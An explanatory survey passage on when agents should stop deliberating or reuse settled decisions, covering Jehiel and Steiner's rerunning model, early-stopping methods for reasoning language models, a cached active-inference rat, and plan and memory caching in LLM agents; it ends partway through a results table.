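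The robot could do much better with the same simulations if it averaged their payoffs instead of counting which road won each deliberation. With 1,000 trips pooled from 50 deliberations, it would choose road B about 96% of the time. Counting ignores how much better the winning road did, so a deliberation decided by a single accident counts the same as one decided by a few minutes of travel time.

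### Rerunning a decision process

An agent may be able to rerun its decision process but not keep count of the results. *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints* (Jehiel and Steiner, 2018), a working paper from the economics institute CERGE-EI, models an agent that draws a signal, then either acts on it or forgets it and draws another. Signals are independent and free, but the agent remembers only the latest one. The paper examines whether such an agent should act on its first signal or can gain by drawing again.

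In one example, an investment pays 1 if the economy is in a good state and −2 if it is in a bad one. Not investing pays 0. The two states are equally likely, and signals are right 90% of the time. The agent invests if its latest signal is good. After one good signal, investing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average. If the agent instead draws once more and follows the new signal, it gets 0.79 on average. A second good signal doesn't change its decision. But there is an 18% chance that the second signal is bad. The two signals then cancel out, and investing would lose 0.5 on average, so the agent gains by staying out. After a bad first signal, drawing again lowers the average payoff from 0 to −0.09.

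Jehiel and Steiner call a decision process second-thought-free if, for every action it might recommend, the agent expects at least as high a payoff from taking that action as from running the process once more and following the new recommendation. They prove that the best process available to the agent is always second-thought-free. If rerunning the process after some recommendation raised the expected payoff, the agent could improve the process by rerunning it slightly more often in that case.

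They also show that the agent must be exactly indifferent between acting and rerunning. Two runs of the same process have the same average payoff. If the agent strictly preferred acting after one recommendation, it would have to prefer rerunning after some other recommendation, and the process would fail the condition.

Always acting on the first signal is not the agent's best strategy in the investment example. Under Jehiel and Steiner's solution for choices between two actions, the agent should always act on a bad signal, but invest on a good one only about 65% of the time and otherwise draw another signal. This raises its average payoff only from 0.35 to 0.36. With just enough memory to wait for two matching signals, it would average 0.47.

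The agent can do better still if it requires a longer run of matching signals before the riskier action. A UC Irvine page for probability students derives the repeat formula for runs of different lengths. By that formula, an agent that waits for three good signals in a row before investing, but only two bad ones before declining, averages 0.48. It needs about 3.0 signals on average, compared with 2.3 when two matching signals are enough for either action. Likewise, if a mistake on road A can put the robot in the river, the robot should require a longer run of As than of Bs.

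Selective rerunning helps most when one answer is much more trustworthy than the other. In another example in the working paper, the agent must guess which of two equally likely states is true. One signal is right 90% of the time but appears in only 20% of draws, and the other is right 60% of the time. An agent that acts on its first signal guesses correctly 66% of the time. If it always accepts the more reliable signal but accepts the other only 15% of the time, drawing again otherwise, its accuracy rises to 79%.

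The journal version of the paper applies this to rare events. Jehiel and Steiner imagine an agent that has to judge whether flying is safe, with one accident per million flights, or dangerous, with ten. Both are equally likely at first, and the agent remembers only the last flight it looked up. Nearly every flight it looks up will be uneventful, but an uneventful flight is very weak evidence that flying is safe. Even an agent that remembered 1,000 of them in a row could raise the probability that flying is safe only from 50% to 50.2%. The agent should therefore discard almost all uneventful flights and keep looking. With the best policy it would be right about 76% of the time, while an agent that judged by the first flight would do hardly better than chance.

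Selective rerunning also affects what an agent can infer from its past decisions. In the journal version's investment example, the payoffs are 1 and −1 and the good state has a probability of 2/3, so conflicting signals leave the good state more likely. The agent should therefore sometimes draw again after a bad signal. Jehiel and Steiner compare this to confirmation bias, since the agent is more likely to discard evidence against what it already believed. Under the best policy, it invests in about 15% of bad states, although only 10% of signals in those states are good. If it reran the process after every bad signal, it would always end up investing. An agent that later treated its final decisions as unfiltered signals would overestimate the evidence for investing.

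Slow decisions are also less reliable in this model. An agent that has drawn many times has probably kept getting the surprising signal, so it is more likely to be in the surprising state, where it makes more mistakes. Under the lead rule, the robot's odds of being right when it stops are the same however long it took. The repeat rule falls in between. With k = 5 and p = 0.6, the robot is right 88% of the time if its first five answers match, and 84% of the time if it takes longer.

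In another 2019 version, Jehiel and Steiner extend the second-thought-free condition to an agent with a better memory, which has a limited number of memory states it could use to count repeats. The condition doesn't depend on how the agent reasons. An observer who knows the payoffs can check it from a record of the agent's actions and the true state of the world each time.

But a decision process can meet the condition without being good. A robot that always takes road A, even when the road is flooded, meets it automatically, because a second run would produce the same choice and so could never improve on the first.

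## Language models whose answer settles before their reasoning ends

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. It writes the trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, ends it with a closing marker, and then writes its final answer. Every token takes time and electricity, so the length of the trace roughly measures how much computation the model used. Models often reach an answer and then keep checking it for hundreds of tokens without changing it, so researchers have looked for ways to end the reasoning once the answer has settled. These methods shorten deliberation within one decision, and the model still reasons afresh about each new question.

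Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, give the example of Carlos, who spends $90 planting a lemon tree that then earns him $7.50 a year. A model calculates that he will start earning money after 12 years, double-checks its working and keeps the same answer. On a strict reading, the answer is the 13th year, because after 12 years Carlos has only recovered his $90. The check repeated the misreading, so stopping before it would have lost nothing.

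### Two earlier methods

Researchers applied the repeat rule to language models before those models wrote long reasoning traces. In 2020, Zhou and co-authors proposed patience-based early exit for models that classify text by passing it through a stack of layers. They attached a small classifier to each layer to give a provisional answer, and ended the computation once a set number of consecutive layers, called the "patience", had agreed. These models gave a label without any written reasoning, so the method reduced the number of layers used rather than the amount of text written.

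In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) based a training reward on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For each training question, they had a model write four chains of reasoning, scored each chain by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for length, and trained the model on the highest-scoring chain. Russell and Wefald's agent estimates the value of a computation before running it, whereas De Sabbata and colleagues scored finished chains using known answers.

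Three small models trained with the method wrote 20 to 27% fewer tokens than those trained with a similar method that selected chains only for correctness, with about the same accuracy. They wrote only about 100 tokens of reasoning per question. Newer reasoning models write thousands, so stopping early can save many more tokens. Liu and Wang applied the repeat rule to the sentences of a reasoning trace. Later researchers tried stopping when the model was confident in a trial answer, when its sentences became repetitive, or when a classifier detected that it was ready to answer.

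### Finding when the answer settled

Researchers find the settling point after the model has finished. They save the whole trace, cut it at a series of checkpoints and insert the closing marker at each cut, so that the model has to answer from the reasoning up to that point. The settling point is the earliest checkpoint after which the forced answer no longer changes. If the forced answers are 7, 12, 9, 12 and 12, the answer settled at the fourth checkpoint, although 12 first appeared at the second.

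Liu and Wang put a checkpoint after every sentence. Their main model was R1-Qwen-32B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its own R1 model. On NaturalQuestions (factual questions), the answer most often settled almost immediately. The most common settling point was about 80% of the way through the trace on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics), and about 90% on GPQA (graduate-level science) and AIME (a harder mathematics contest). They report in the abstract that answers to mathematics problems typically settle after 60% of the steps. That figure may be an average, which would be lower than the most common settling points because some answers settled much earlier.

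In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Chris Russell (2026) report much earlier settling. They examined 500 traces by Qwen3-4B, a small model, on MATH-500, with up to 40 checkpoints in each. In 87.8% of the traces, the model had an early answer that was correct and stayed correct at every later checkpoint. In those traces, the first such answer came a median of 21% of the way through.

If the model had stopped at that point whenever there was one, its average trace would have shrunk from 4,151 tokens to 1,704. This is a potential saving rather than one a usable method has achieved, because the rule depends on the correct answer and the unwritten part of the trace, which a model doesn't have while it is reasoning. The rule would also have raised accuracy from 85.6% to 94.4%, but most of that gain arose because a limit of 8,192 tokens cut off some traces before the model had answered. With twice the limit,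 accuracy would have risen only from 94.0% to 95.4%.

Several differences could explain why one study found a peak at 80% and the other a median of 21%. Qwen3-4B's traces were about twice as long as R1-Qwen-32B's on this benchmark, so it may have done more checking after reaching its answer. Brown and colleagues used at most 40 checkpoints, so they would have missed some brief changes that a check after every sentence would catch. Their median also excludes traces that never reached a lasting correct answer, probably those on the hardest problems.

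Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked at more kinds of task. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. This average combines very different tasks:

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Traces in which the answer changed | Average number of changes per trace |
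| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 76.5% | 1.64 |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 0.61 |
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2% | 0.02 |

These figures ignore short-lived changes. Datta and colleagues often saw an answer go from C to B and back to C within a few sentences, so they counted a new answer only once it had lasted a set number of sentences. Without this filter, the model changed its numeric answers 7.15 times per trace on average. On three harder benchmarks, including problems from the 2026 AIME, models still wrote about a third to two thirds of their reasoning after the last change.

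### Stopping after matching answers

A program can save tokens only if it detects a settled answer without seeing the rest of the trace. Liu and Wang's simplest method is a repeat rule. Each time the model finishes a sentence, the program forces it to answer and compares that answer with the previous one. If ten forced answers in a row match (k = 10), the program ends the reasoning and returns that answer. Otherwise the model continues its trace without the forced answer in it. The rule needs no training and no access to correct answers.

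On NaturalQuestions, this reduced R1-Qwen-32B's token use by 36.7% and raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 38.4%. Extra reasoning sometimes led the model away from a correct answer. When asked who voiced Nala in *The Lion King*, it reached the correct answer, Moira Kelly, but switched to Julie Kavner after further reasoning.

On MATH-500, the same rule reduced R1-Qwen-32B's tokens by 74.7%, but accuracy fell from 91% to 55%. The test had only 100 problems, but a 36-point loss is far too large to be due to chance, and the other four models lost between 23 and 39 points. R1-Qwen-32B's answers most often settled about 80% of the way through a trace, yet the rule stopped it after about a quarter of its usual tokens. The rule must often have stopped the model after ten matching answers that would have changed later.

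A model can easily write ten sentences that restate a problem or set up an equation, and its best guess may not change. Each forced answer is also based on the same text as the previous one plus one more sentence, so ten matching answers are far from independent.

Liu and Wang also tried raising the probability of the closing marker. They had noticed that the marker was often among the model's ten most likely next tokens after a sentence, but that words such as "wait" and "but" were more likely. This method also did badly on MATH-500, where R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy fell to 68%.

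### Reading the model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. To train one, Liu and Wang collected complete traces and found where each answer had settled. They labelled every sentence before that point "continue" and the rest "stop", then trained the probe to predict these labels from the activations so far. During a new trace, the probe gives a probability of "stop" after each sentence, and the program ends the reasoning when that probability passes a threshold. The labels depend only on whether the model's answers agree with each other, so training the probe doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

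The table compares the probe with the repeat rule on R1-Qwen-32B. AIME had too few problems to train a probe on.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning | Repeat rule: accuracy (tokens saved) | Probe: accuracy (tokens saved) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% (36.7%) | 38.0% (47.7%) |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% (18.3%) | 86.8% (33.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% (74.7%) | 90.0% (17.2%) |
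| GPQA | 33.3% | 14.1% (76.5%) | 30.3% (18.1%) |
| AIME | 73.3% | 13.3% (82.0%) | – |

The probe saved much less on the hard benchmarks, but it lost far less accuracy. It still tended to stop late. Liu and Wang read the shortened GPQA traces for questions that the model had originally answered correctly. In 63.6% of them, the probe let the model continue after it had reached the right answer, and in about 15% it stopped the model too soon and the answer was wrong.

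Datta and colleagues used a simpler probe that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained it to predict whether the current forced answer matched the final one. It saved about 500 tokens per query on Qwen3-4B and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. One probe trained on all four tasks did about as well as separate probes for each, which suggests that a model's activations have something in common across tasks when its answer is ready. But this doesn't show that the shared probe would work on a task it wasn't trained on.

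In another test, Brown and colleagues trained a probe like Liu and Wang's for Qwen3-4B. It saved 16% of tokens on MATH-500, but accuracy fell from 93.9% to 90.5%, a bigger loss than Liu and Wang had found with R1-Qwen-32B. At the most cautious threshold they tried, accuracy fell by only about half a point, but the probe saved almost no tokens.

### Training the model to stop

Brown and colleagues changed the model itself so that it learned when to write its closing marker. They sampled 20 traces on each of 50 mathematics problems and labelled the checkpoints the same way Liu and Wang did. Training raised the probability of the closing marker at "stop" checkpoints and lowered it at "continue" checkpoints. It also penalised changes to the model's other predictions. Without that penalty, the model stopped giving usable answers and its accuracy fell to 0.03%. The finished model writes the closing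 marker sooner without needing a probe or forced answers.

On MATH-500, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the trained Qwen3-4B used 39.9% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 95.23% to 94.73%. Qwen3-8B used 38.7% fewer tokens and lost 0.22 points of accuracy. Both losses are small enough to be due to chance. The retrospective rule would have saved about 57% of tokens for Qwen3-4B at the same limit, so the trained model seems to have achieved a good part of that saving.

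Setting a lower token limit worked much worse. When Brown and colleagues capped the original model at 4,096 tokens, it used slightly more tokens on average than the trained model and got only 87.7% right. A cap cuts tokens from hard problems that need them, but doesn't shorten the already short traces that continue after the answer has settled.

Some of the saving may come from a general push to stop. In a single run with randomly shuffled labels and a stronger push to stop, the model still got 86.8% right, using 1,296 tokens on average. But the properly trained model had also learned something about which answers would last. Brown and colleagues compared pairs of equally long partial traces that both currently gave the right answer, though only one would keep giving it. The trained model assigned the closing marker a higher probability in the lasting case about 70% of the time, while the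 original model did no better than chance.

The training had mixed effects on other tests. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, but fell by 2.6 on problems from another mathematics contest and by 3.7 on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems. On 128 harder problems, the same setting reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 80.5%. A gentler setting reduced it by only about one point, but saved just 8.1% of tokens when Brown and colleagues tried it on the contest problems. It seems that fewer tokens can be saved on harder problems without losing accuracy.

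Using fewer tokens also doesn't save a proportionate amount of time. When one chip handled one problem at a time, the median time fell from 13.25 to 7.66 seconds. When it handled 32 at once, the total for 100 problems fell only from 324 to 302 seconds. DEER, a rival method that tests the model's confidence in trial answers, also used fewer tokens than the original model but took 521 seconds, because its checks took more time than the shorter reasoning saved. These are single timings, though.

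### More reasoning can undo a correct answer

Some methods for shortening reasoning traces assume that once a model has reached the right answer, more reasoning won't lead it to a wrong one. If so, a program could find the shortest sufficient trace by repeatedly halving the range it searches. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey and audit of the field. They picked random stopping points in saved traces, generated eight answers at each point and compared the accuracy of earlier and later points.

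Accuracy rose with more reasoning on average, but individual traces had more reversals than random variation in the answers would explain. Averaged over all pairs of points, the drop in accuracy from the earlier point to the later one was 1.17 percentage points larger than expected from chance. The excess was 3.55 points for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. These effects are small, and Nguyen and colleagues had the resources to test only some of the models and problems, but the results show that the assumption that accuracy never falls with more reasoning isn't strictly true.

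Nguyen and colleagues checked how often a correct answer from one stopping method was followed by a wrong answer from a method that stopped later on the same trace. For gpt-oss-20b, this happened 0.8% of the time on AIME and 13.3% on GPQA. For R1-Qwen3-8B, a small model trained by DeepSeek, it happened 1.6% of the time on MATH-500 and 20.6% on HaluEval, a test of factual errors. On some tasks, then, a single correct forced answer is much weaker evidence that the model has finished.

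The audit's overall results for stopping methods are less encouraging than those of the studies that proposed them. Nguyen and colleagues replayed ten methods, not including Settle, on five models. On mathematics and science, Liu and Wang's repeat rule reduced accuracy by 1 to 15 points, depending on the model. One trained detector reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82% to 45%. On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B got 56.9% right with full reasoning, 52.4% with none, and only 46.5% when DEER stopped it partway.

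Most of the failures came from stopping before the model had a reliable answer. The reversals are a reason not to assume that the longest trace is best, but they don't make early stopping safer. A program with access only to the trace so far can't predict whether the next change will fix a mistake or introduce a new one.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that choosing, with hindsight, the shortest reasoning budget that gave a correct answer to each question would raise R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 54% to 73%. Some of that gain is luck, because many of these questions have only two possible answers, and a model that guesses afresh at several budgets will probably be right at least once by chance. Brown and colleagues' retrospective rule is less affected by lucky guesses because it requires the answer to stay correct.

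### Whether a forced answer is the model's decision

Datta and colleagues' title claims that models decide early and explain later. If so, a forced answer halfway through a trace reveals a decision the model has already made. Whether this is true doesn't matter for choosing when to stop. If a program stops the model at that point, the user gets the forced answer, so all that matters is whether that answer is as good as the one full reasoning would give.

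The claim is much harder to support as a description of how the model reaches its answer. A forced answer shows which option was most probable, but not by how much. Suppose a model gives option A a 30% chance before it starts reasoning and each of the three others a little over 23%. After a thousand tokens, it gives A 99%. Every forced answer could be A, and the method would record that the answer never changed. But the reasoning turned a guess into a well-supported conclusion, and it might have turned up a reason to choose B. Reasoning can be worth doing even if the answer usually stays the same, as with the delivery robot's simulation, which left its choice unchanged nine times out of ten.

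Forcing an answer also changes what the model does, because it puts the closing marker where the model would not have put it and makes the model answer even if its reasoning has not yet favoured any option. Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs that models carried on reasoning after a forced stop, such as a new reasoning marker or words like "wait" and "hmm" in the final answer. Qwen3.5-4B showed these signs in nearly half of its early stops, while gpt-oss-20b almost never did. This method will misclassify some answers, but the difference between the two models is large. For Qwen3.5-4B at least, many early forced answers seem to interrupt the reasoning rather than report a decision the model had already reached.

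The probes are better evidence of early decisions because they read the activations without interrupting the model. They can predict fairly well whether the current answer will match the final one. But an answer may be predictable because the problem is easy, and a probe could learn to recognise easy problems without detecting any decision.

The later part of a trace can also be useful to a reader even if it never changes the answer. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model score, from 10 to 100, how well the retained reasoning supported the final answer. On TruthfulQA, every stopping method they scored was at least 9.8 points below full reasoning, even when the answer was correct. The extra tokens may therefore be worth generating when someone has to check the answer.

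### From mathematics to open-ended choices

Mathematics suits these methods because a program can easily tell whether two answers are the same, which is harder with open-ended answers. For search queries, Datta and colleagues represented each query's meaning as a list of numbers and treated two queries as equal if their lists were similar enough. Their probe could save 100 tokens and still produce queries very close to the final ones. But queries with similar wording can differ in important ways. A query about flights on 3 May is nearly identical to one about flights on 4 May, but it finds the wrong flights for someone travelling on the 4th.

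Computer programs are even harder to compare. Nguyen and colleagues left methods that compare complete trial answers out of their main coding test, because a trial program averaged about 600 tokens and usually opened with boilerplate. The other methods often did badly. Qwen3.5-9B solved 53% of the coding problems with full reasoning, 36% with none, and 38.5% with a method that stops reasoning when the model's uncertainty falls.

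Choosing a tool is closer to the decisions an agent makes, and it gave the most stable results. Qwen3-4B picked the same tool at every checkpoint in 97.7% of traces. But the model had to choose one tool from a fixed list, and the researchers recorded only the tool's name. An agent that settles immediately on "send email" may still need to work out whom to send it to and what to attach. Datta and colleagues measured whether the choice changed, not whether it was right, so a model that always picked the wrong tool would look just as settled.

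Brown and colleagues found that labels based on the model's agreement with itself differed from labels based on the correct answers more often when problems were harder. The two differed at 1.6% of checkpoints on their original problems and at 4.8% after they added harder ones. Most of these differences presumably came from traces in which the model had settled on a wrong answer, so training on agreement labels taught it to stop there. Brown and colleagues defend this by arguing that the rest of the trace didn't correct the mistake anyway. That is reasonable for the traces they recorded, but 45.9% of Qwen3-4B's training traces had hit the token limit, and some of those answers might have changed if the model had continued.

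On mathematics problems, a researcher can count how many correct answers a stopping rule loses. If a model is choosing a supplier or planning a delivery route, there may be no answer key. The researcher can then measure how often the shortened reasoning reaches the same answer as the full reasoning, but not how often either answer is right.

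## How a settled decision is stored and reused

A cached decision is one that an agent reached by deliberating earlier and now stores and reuses. It becomes stale once fresh deliberation would reverse it. Whether the agent notices depends on what it stores, which situations it treats as a match, how confident it must be before reusing a decision, and how it updates what it has stored.

### What the delivery robot could store

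The simplest entry is an action, such as "take road A". Using it takes almost no computation, but the robot can't adjust it, because the entry leaves out the reasons for choosing A.

If the robot stores values instead (10 for road A and 8 for road B), it can make small corrections without deliberating again. When the town introduces a toll of 3 on road A, the robot subtracts 3 and switches to B. But both values assume unbreakable goods, and the robot can't use them to work out the values for glassware. If it had stored how often each road causes delays and breakages, it could apply the owner's new priorities to those facts. That takes more computation each morning and comes close to deliberating again.

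Storing a whole plan saves the most work, but more of it can go out of date. If a plan has ten steps and each independently has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, at least one step will fail on nearly 10% of days.

Each entry also needs conditions that specify when it applies. If the entry is "take A if the road is dry and the goods are unbreakable", it doesn't apply on the first morning with glassware, so the robot deliberates. Adding conditions catches more changes, but each combination then needs its own entry. Seven days of the week, three kinds of weather and four kinds of cargo make 84 combinations. The robot would need 84 deliberations to fill the cache, and some combinations would occur too rarely to justify the effort. It could deliberate less by accepting near matches, such as treating drizzle as dry weather, but it would sometimes reuse an answer when the difference mattered.

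| What the robot stores | Road A floods | The town improves road B | The goods become fragile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Take A" | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| "Take A if the road is dry and the goods are unbreakable" | Catches it if the robot checks the road first | Misses it | Catches it |
| The value of each road, updated after each trip | Catches it after some bad trips | Misses it | Misses it if the robot scores trips by punctuality |
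| How often each road causes delays and breakages, updated after each trip | Catches it after some bad trips | Misses it | Catches it |

All four designs miss the improvement to road B, because none of them gives the robot new information about B.

The confidence an agent needs before reusing a stored decision depends on how much it could lose, so a single threshold for all decisions will be too cautious for some and too lax for others. Suppose the robot believes with probability p that road A is still better, and would lose L by taking A when it isn't. Deliberating uses up c and always finds the better road. Reusing the stored decision loses (1 − p)L on average, so reusing is better when p is above 1 − c/L. With c = 1 and L = 2, the robot needs to be only 50% sure. If the danger is a flood that raises L to 8, it needs to be 87.5% sure, and if L is 1,000, 99.9% sure.

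Updating a stored value involves a similar compromise. Suppose the robot has made 100 trips on road A, each worth 10, when the road floods permanently. If it stores a plain average of all its trips, it needs 26 flooded trips before A's stored value falls below 8. If it moves the stored value a fifth of the way towards each new result, it needs only two. But two unlucky trips in a row on a sound road would also make it switch, and once it was using B, it would get no new results from A to correct the mistake.

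### A simulated rat with a cache

Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, tested three kinds of cache on a simulated rat. The rat runs through a double T-maze, turning left or right at two junctions to reach one of four arms. Only one arm holds a reward at a time, and the reward appears there on 95% of trials. It is in the left-left arm for trials 1 to 20 and in the right-right arm for trials 21 to 40. The rat has to infer the context (which arm currently holds the reward) from its successes and failures. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

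The rat chooses its moves by active inference, a framework that treats both perceiving and acting as inference. It has 17 policies, or sequences of moves, only four of which can lead to a reward. It scores each policy by its expected free energy. The score is lower, and therefore better, if the policy is likely to bring about outcomes the rat prefers and to reduce the rat's uncertainty. The rat converts the scores into probabilities, giving the best score the highest probability, and draws its next move from them.

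Each trial takes four moves. Before each move, a fully deliberating rat estimates its location and the context, predicts where it could go next, and scores every policy through to the end. Much of this work is repetitive, because a policy's score from a given location in a given context stays the same as long as the maze and the rat's preferences do. The rat can therefore store the probability of each policy for each of the 40 states (10 locations in each of 4 contexts), and after that it only has to work out which state it is in.

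To decide whether to reuse a policy, the rat multiplies the policy's stored probability in each context by its confidence that it is in that context, then adds the results. If the total is above 0.9, it follows the policy without further deliberation. Suppose the left-left policy has a stored probability of 0.96 in the left-left context and 0.02 in the right-right context. A rat that is 95% confident it is in the left-left context gets a total of 0.913 and reuses the policy. If its confidence falls to 83%, the total falls to 0.80, so the rat deliberates.

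When the rat deliberates, it also updates the cache:

new P(π|s) = old P(π|s) + w × (π̂ − old P(π|s))

P(π|s) is the stored probability of policy π in state s, π̂ is the new probability from the rat's latest deliberation, and w is the strength of its belief that it is in state s. The rat moves each stored probability towards the new one, and moves it further when it is surer of its state. With a stored probability of 0.6, a new one of 0.95 and w = 0.8, the stored probability rises to 0.88. Another deliberation with the same result raises it to about 0.94, which is high enough to reuse if the rat is sure of its state.

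A rat does not update the stored probabilities when it reuses a policy. If rewards are missing, the rat doubts that it is in the same context and returns to deliberation.

The three schemes use the cache at different points in the deliberation:

| Where the rat checks the cache | What it does first | When it reuses policies | Mean time per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the trial | Nothing new: it relies on its beliefs from the end of the last trial | For whole trials, from about trial 5 | 0.0054 seconds |
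| During planning | Estimates its current state and predicts the next one | For the fourth move from about trial 5, later for the third as well | 0.006 seconds |
| During policy evaluation | Also looks further ahead along each policy until it finds a reliable entry | About equally often at all four moves | 0.0083 seconds |

Checking the cache during policy evaluation took about 54% longer than checking it before the trial. These averages compare only the three schemes, so they don't measure the time saved over full deliberation. When the cache was checked before the trial, computing time fell as the rat began to reuse policies, rose after the reward moved, and fell again once the rat had settled on the new arm.

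A rat that checks the cache during planning never reuses a policy for a whole trial. The stored probabilities are lower near the start of the maze than near the reward, so none exceeds 0.9 at the first move. A rat that looks further ahead can use the higher probabilities near the reward to settle its first move, but looking ahead takes time.

### After the reward moves

In trials 21 to 24, the rat kept going to the left-left arm. It then lost confidence in the context, went back to deliberating and explored other arms. By about trial 30, it was confident enough to reuse a policy again, this time for the right-right arm.

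How quickly the rat gives up on the old context depends on how stable it expects contexts to be. Maisto and colleagues put this expectation at 99% per trial when they describe the task, but at 90% when they report the results. Suppose the rat was certain of the left-left context at the end of trial 20 and then found no reward there. By Bayes' rule, it should still give that context a probability of about 83% if it expects 99% stability, but only 31% if it expects 90%. At 99%, a second failure would reduce the probability to about 19%. Either way, two failures are enough to make the rat doubt the old context, but it still has to find out which of the other three arms holds the reward.

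A rat that deliberated on every trial would also expect the context to be stable, so it would probably make some of the same mistakes. Maisto and colleagues suggest that severe inflexibility may come from failing to monitor the context as well as from reusing a policy.

Because the cache has separate entries for each context, learning the new route doesn't erase the old one. The rat wrongly changes some of the left-left entries while it is unsure of the context, but only slightly, because it soon identifies the new context. If the reward returned to the left-left arm, the rat could use those entries again. An earlier account of habit, *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016), lacks this protection. Its agent learns habits from its own goal-directed behaviour, on the assumption that the best next state depends only on the present state, not on context or time.

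Checking the cache before the trial works badly if contexts alternate. Suppose the reward switched arms on every trial and a light at the entrance showed where it was. The rat would consult its cache before looking at the light, so it would rely on its belief about the previous trial. Whenever it was confident enough to reuse a policy, it would choose the arm that held the reward on that trial. Maisto and colleagues compare this to a person who hears that the coffee machine is broken and still tries to use it. Under the other two schemes, the rat avoids this mistake because it estimates its current state first. Without the light, even full deliberation would help little, because the rat expects the context to stay the same.

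All three caches have further limits. A rat that reuses policies explores less, and one that checks its cache during planning or policy evaluation may settle for a small reward nearby and miss a larger one further away. The method also requires the rat to know where each move leads, visit each state only once, have a good policy among its 17 and keep the same preferences. The delivery robot's preferences would change when its owner starts shipping glassware. Maisto and colleagues did not simulate a change like this, since they moved the reward but did not alter how much the rat wanted it.

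They also discuss setting the threshold by how much computation reuse saves. If the cached method has two thirds of the complexity of full deliberation, the agent could use it once it is at least 67% accurate. This rule ignores how bad a mistake would be, so it would be too lax for the robot on a road that might flood.

### Plans that language-model agents reuse

*AgenticCache* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of stored work in language-model systems: the model's internal calculations for a passage of text, complete answers to earlier requests, and templates for plans. Reusing internal calculations carries little risk of a stale decision, because the same text would produce the same calculations and the model still has to write a new answer. A system that reuses a complete answer skips the decision. A system that reuses a plan template keeps the steps but still has to fill in the details.

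*Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores plan templates. A small model first reduces each request to a keyword, so a request to average the numbers in a document becomes "mean calculation". If the cache contains exactly that keyword, a small model adapts the stored template to the new request. Otherwise, a large model writes a new plan. If that plan leads to a correct answer, the system removes names and numbers from it and stores the rest as a template.

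On average across five sets of tasks, the system cut costs by about 50% and kept about 97% of the accuracy of always using the large model. It also answered 100 questions about company finances in 27% less time. The savings varied widely. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27, while accuracy fell from 37.6% to 37.0%. Few of those tasks matched a stored plan at the start, and most of the benefit came when the agent had to revise its plan partway through. On the 2024 problems from a mathematics contest, the cost fell by only a quarter, and accuracy fell from 64.5% to 61.3%.

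Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the cache and the strictness of matching on the finance questions:

| Cache | Requests that matched | Cost | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One plan, exact keyword | 2% | $3.97 | 92.0% |
| 100 plans, exact keyword | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Keyword similarity above 80% | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Keyword similarity above 60% | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

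The table shows that the agent became cheaper but less accurate as it reused more plans. With about a hundred questions, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance, but the 15-point drop in accuracy from the first row to the last is too large to be explained that way. Zhang and colleagues also report that accuracy was about the same whether or not a request matched a stored plan. That suggests reuse does no harm, but it is weaker evidence than the table, which compares the same questions at different amounts of reuse, because matched and unmatched requests may differ in difficulty.

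Storing more detail did not help. When Zhang and colleagues gave the small model complete records of earlier tasks instead of short templates, it answered 72.0% of the finance questions correctly, and the total cost was slightly higher. They found that the model struggled with long, unfiltered records. Reusing complete answers to similar requests also reduced accuracy a lot, because the system often matched requests that needed different answers. For example, two questions about revenue can be worded almost identically but concern different companies.

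*MeCo* (2026) describes a system for teams of robots that reuses plans from similar tasks without calling a language model. If reuse doesn't produce a valid plan, the system calls the model and gives it the state of the environment at the point of failure, so that the model can continue from there. This fallback doesn't help when a reused plan still works but is no longer the best one.

### How errors in stored episodes spread

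Many agents store past episodes and show the language model those most similar to the current task as examples. The model still works on each task, so the agent may save little computation, but the model's answer can largely copy an old one.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that writes code to answer questions about medical records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on computer networks. They found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output, which they call experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

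Xiong and colleagues got better evidence from a test with the driving agent. They retrieved the same examples for each task but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones, and the agent immediately did better. When the agent stored every episode, the uncorrected version fell further behind the corrected one as it completed more tasks.

An error can spread when the robot reuses stored decisions. Suppose the delivery robot wrongly takes road B to Mill Lane and stores the trip. The next day it has a parcel for Mill Court, retrieves the similar trip, takes road B again and stores that trip too. It now has two matching records, but the second adds no evidence that B is better because the robot chose B by reusing the first. On a third delivery nearby, the robot is even more likely to retrieve the mistake.

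Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for adding episodes, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The figures are success rates:

| What the agent adds to its memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond its initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
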